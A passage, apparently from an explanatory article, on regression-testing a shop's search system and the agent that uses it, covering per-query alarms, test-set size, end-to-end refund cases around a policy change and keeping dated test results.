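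A high average overlap can hide a serious failure. If one query in a set of 200 loses all its old results and the others stay the same, the average overlap is still 0.995. The shop should therefore also set an alarm for each important query.

The set of queries must be large enough to catch uncommon failures. If a change breaks 1% of queries at random, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one broken query, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. The set should always include queries about refunds and other payments, because mistakes there cost more.

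Search tests don't show what the agent does with the results, so the shop should also run the agent on a few complete cases. Sahu and Arora tied each test question to a person and a point in time, and got dozens of tests from one invented incident. The shop could similarly test a refund request on the last day of the old policy and another on the first day of the new one.

The shop should keep the dated results of every test. If the 2026 policy appeared in the test on 3 May but not on 10 May, the auditor knows which week's changes to examine, even if the shop kept no snapshots.
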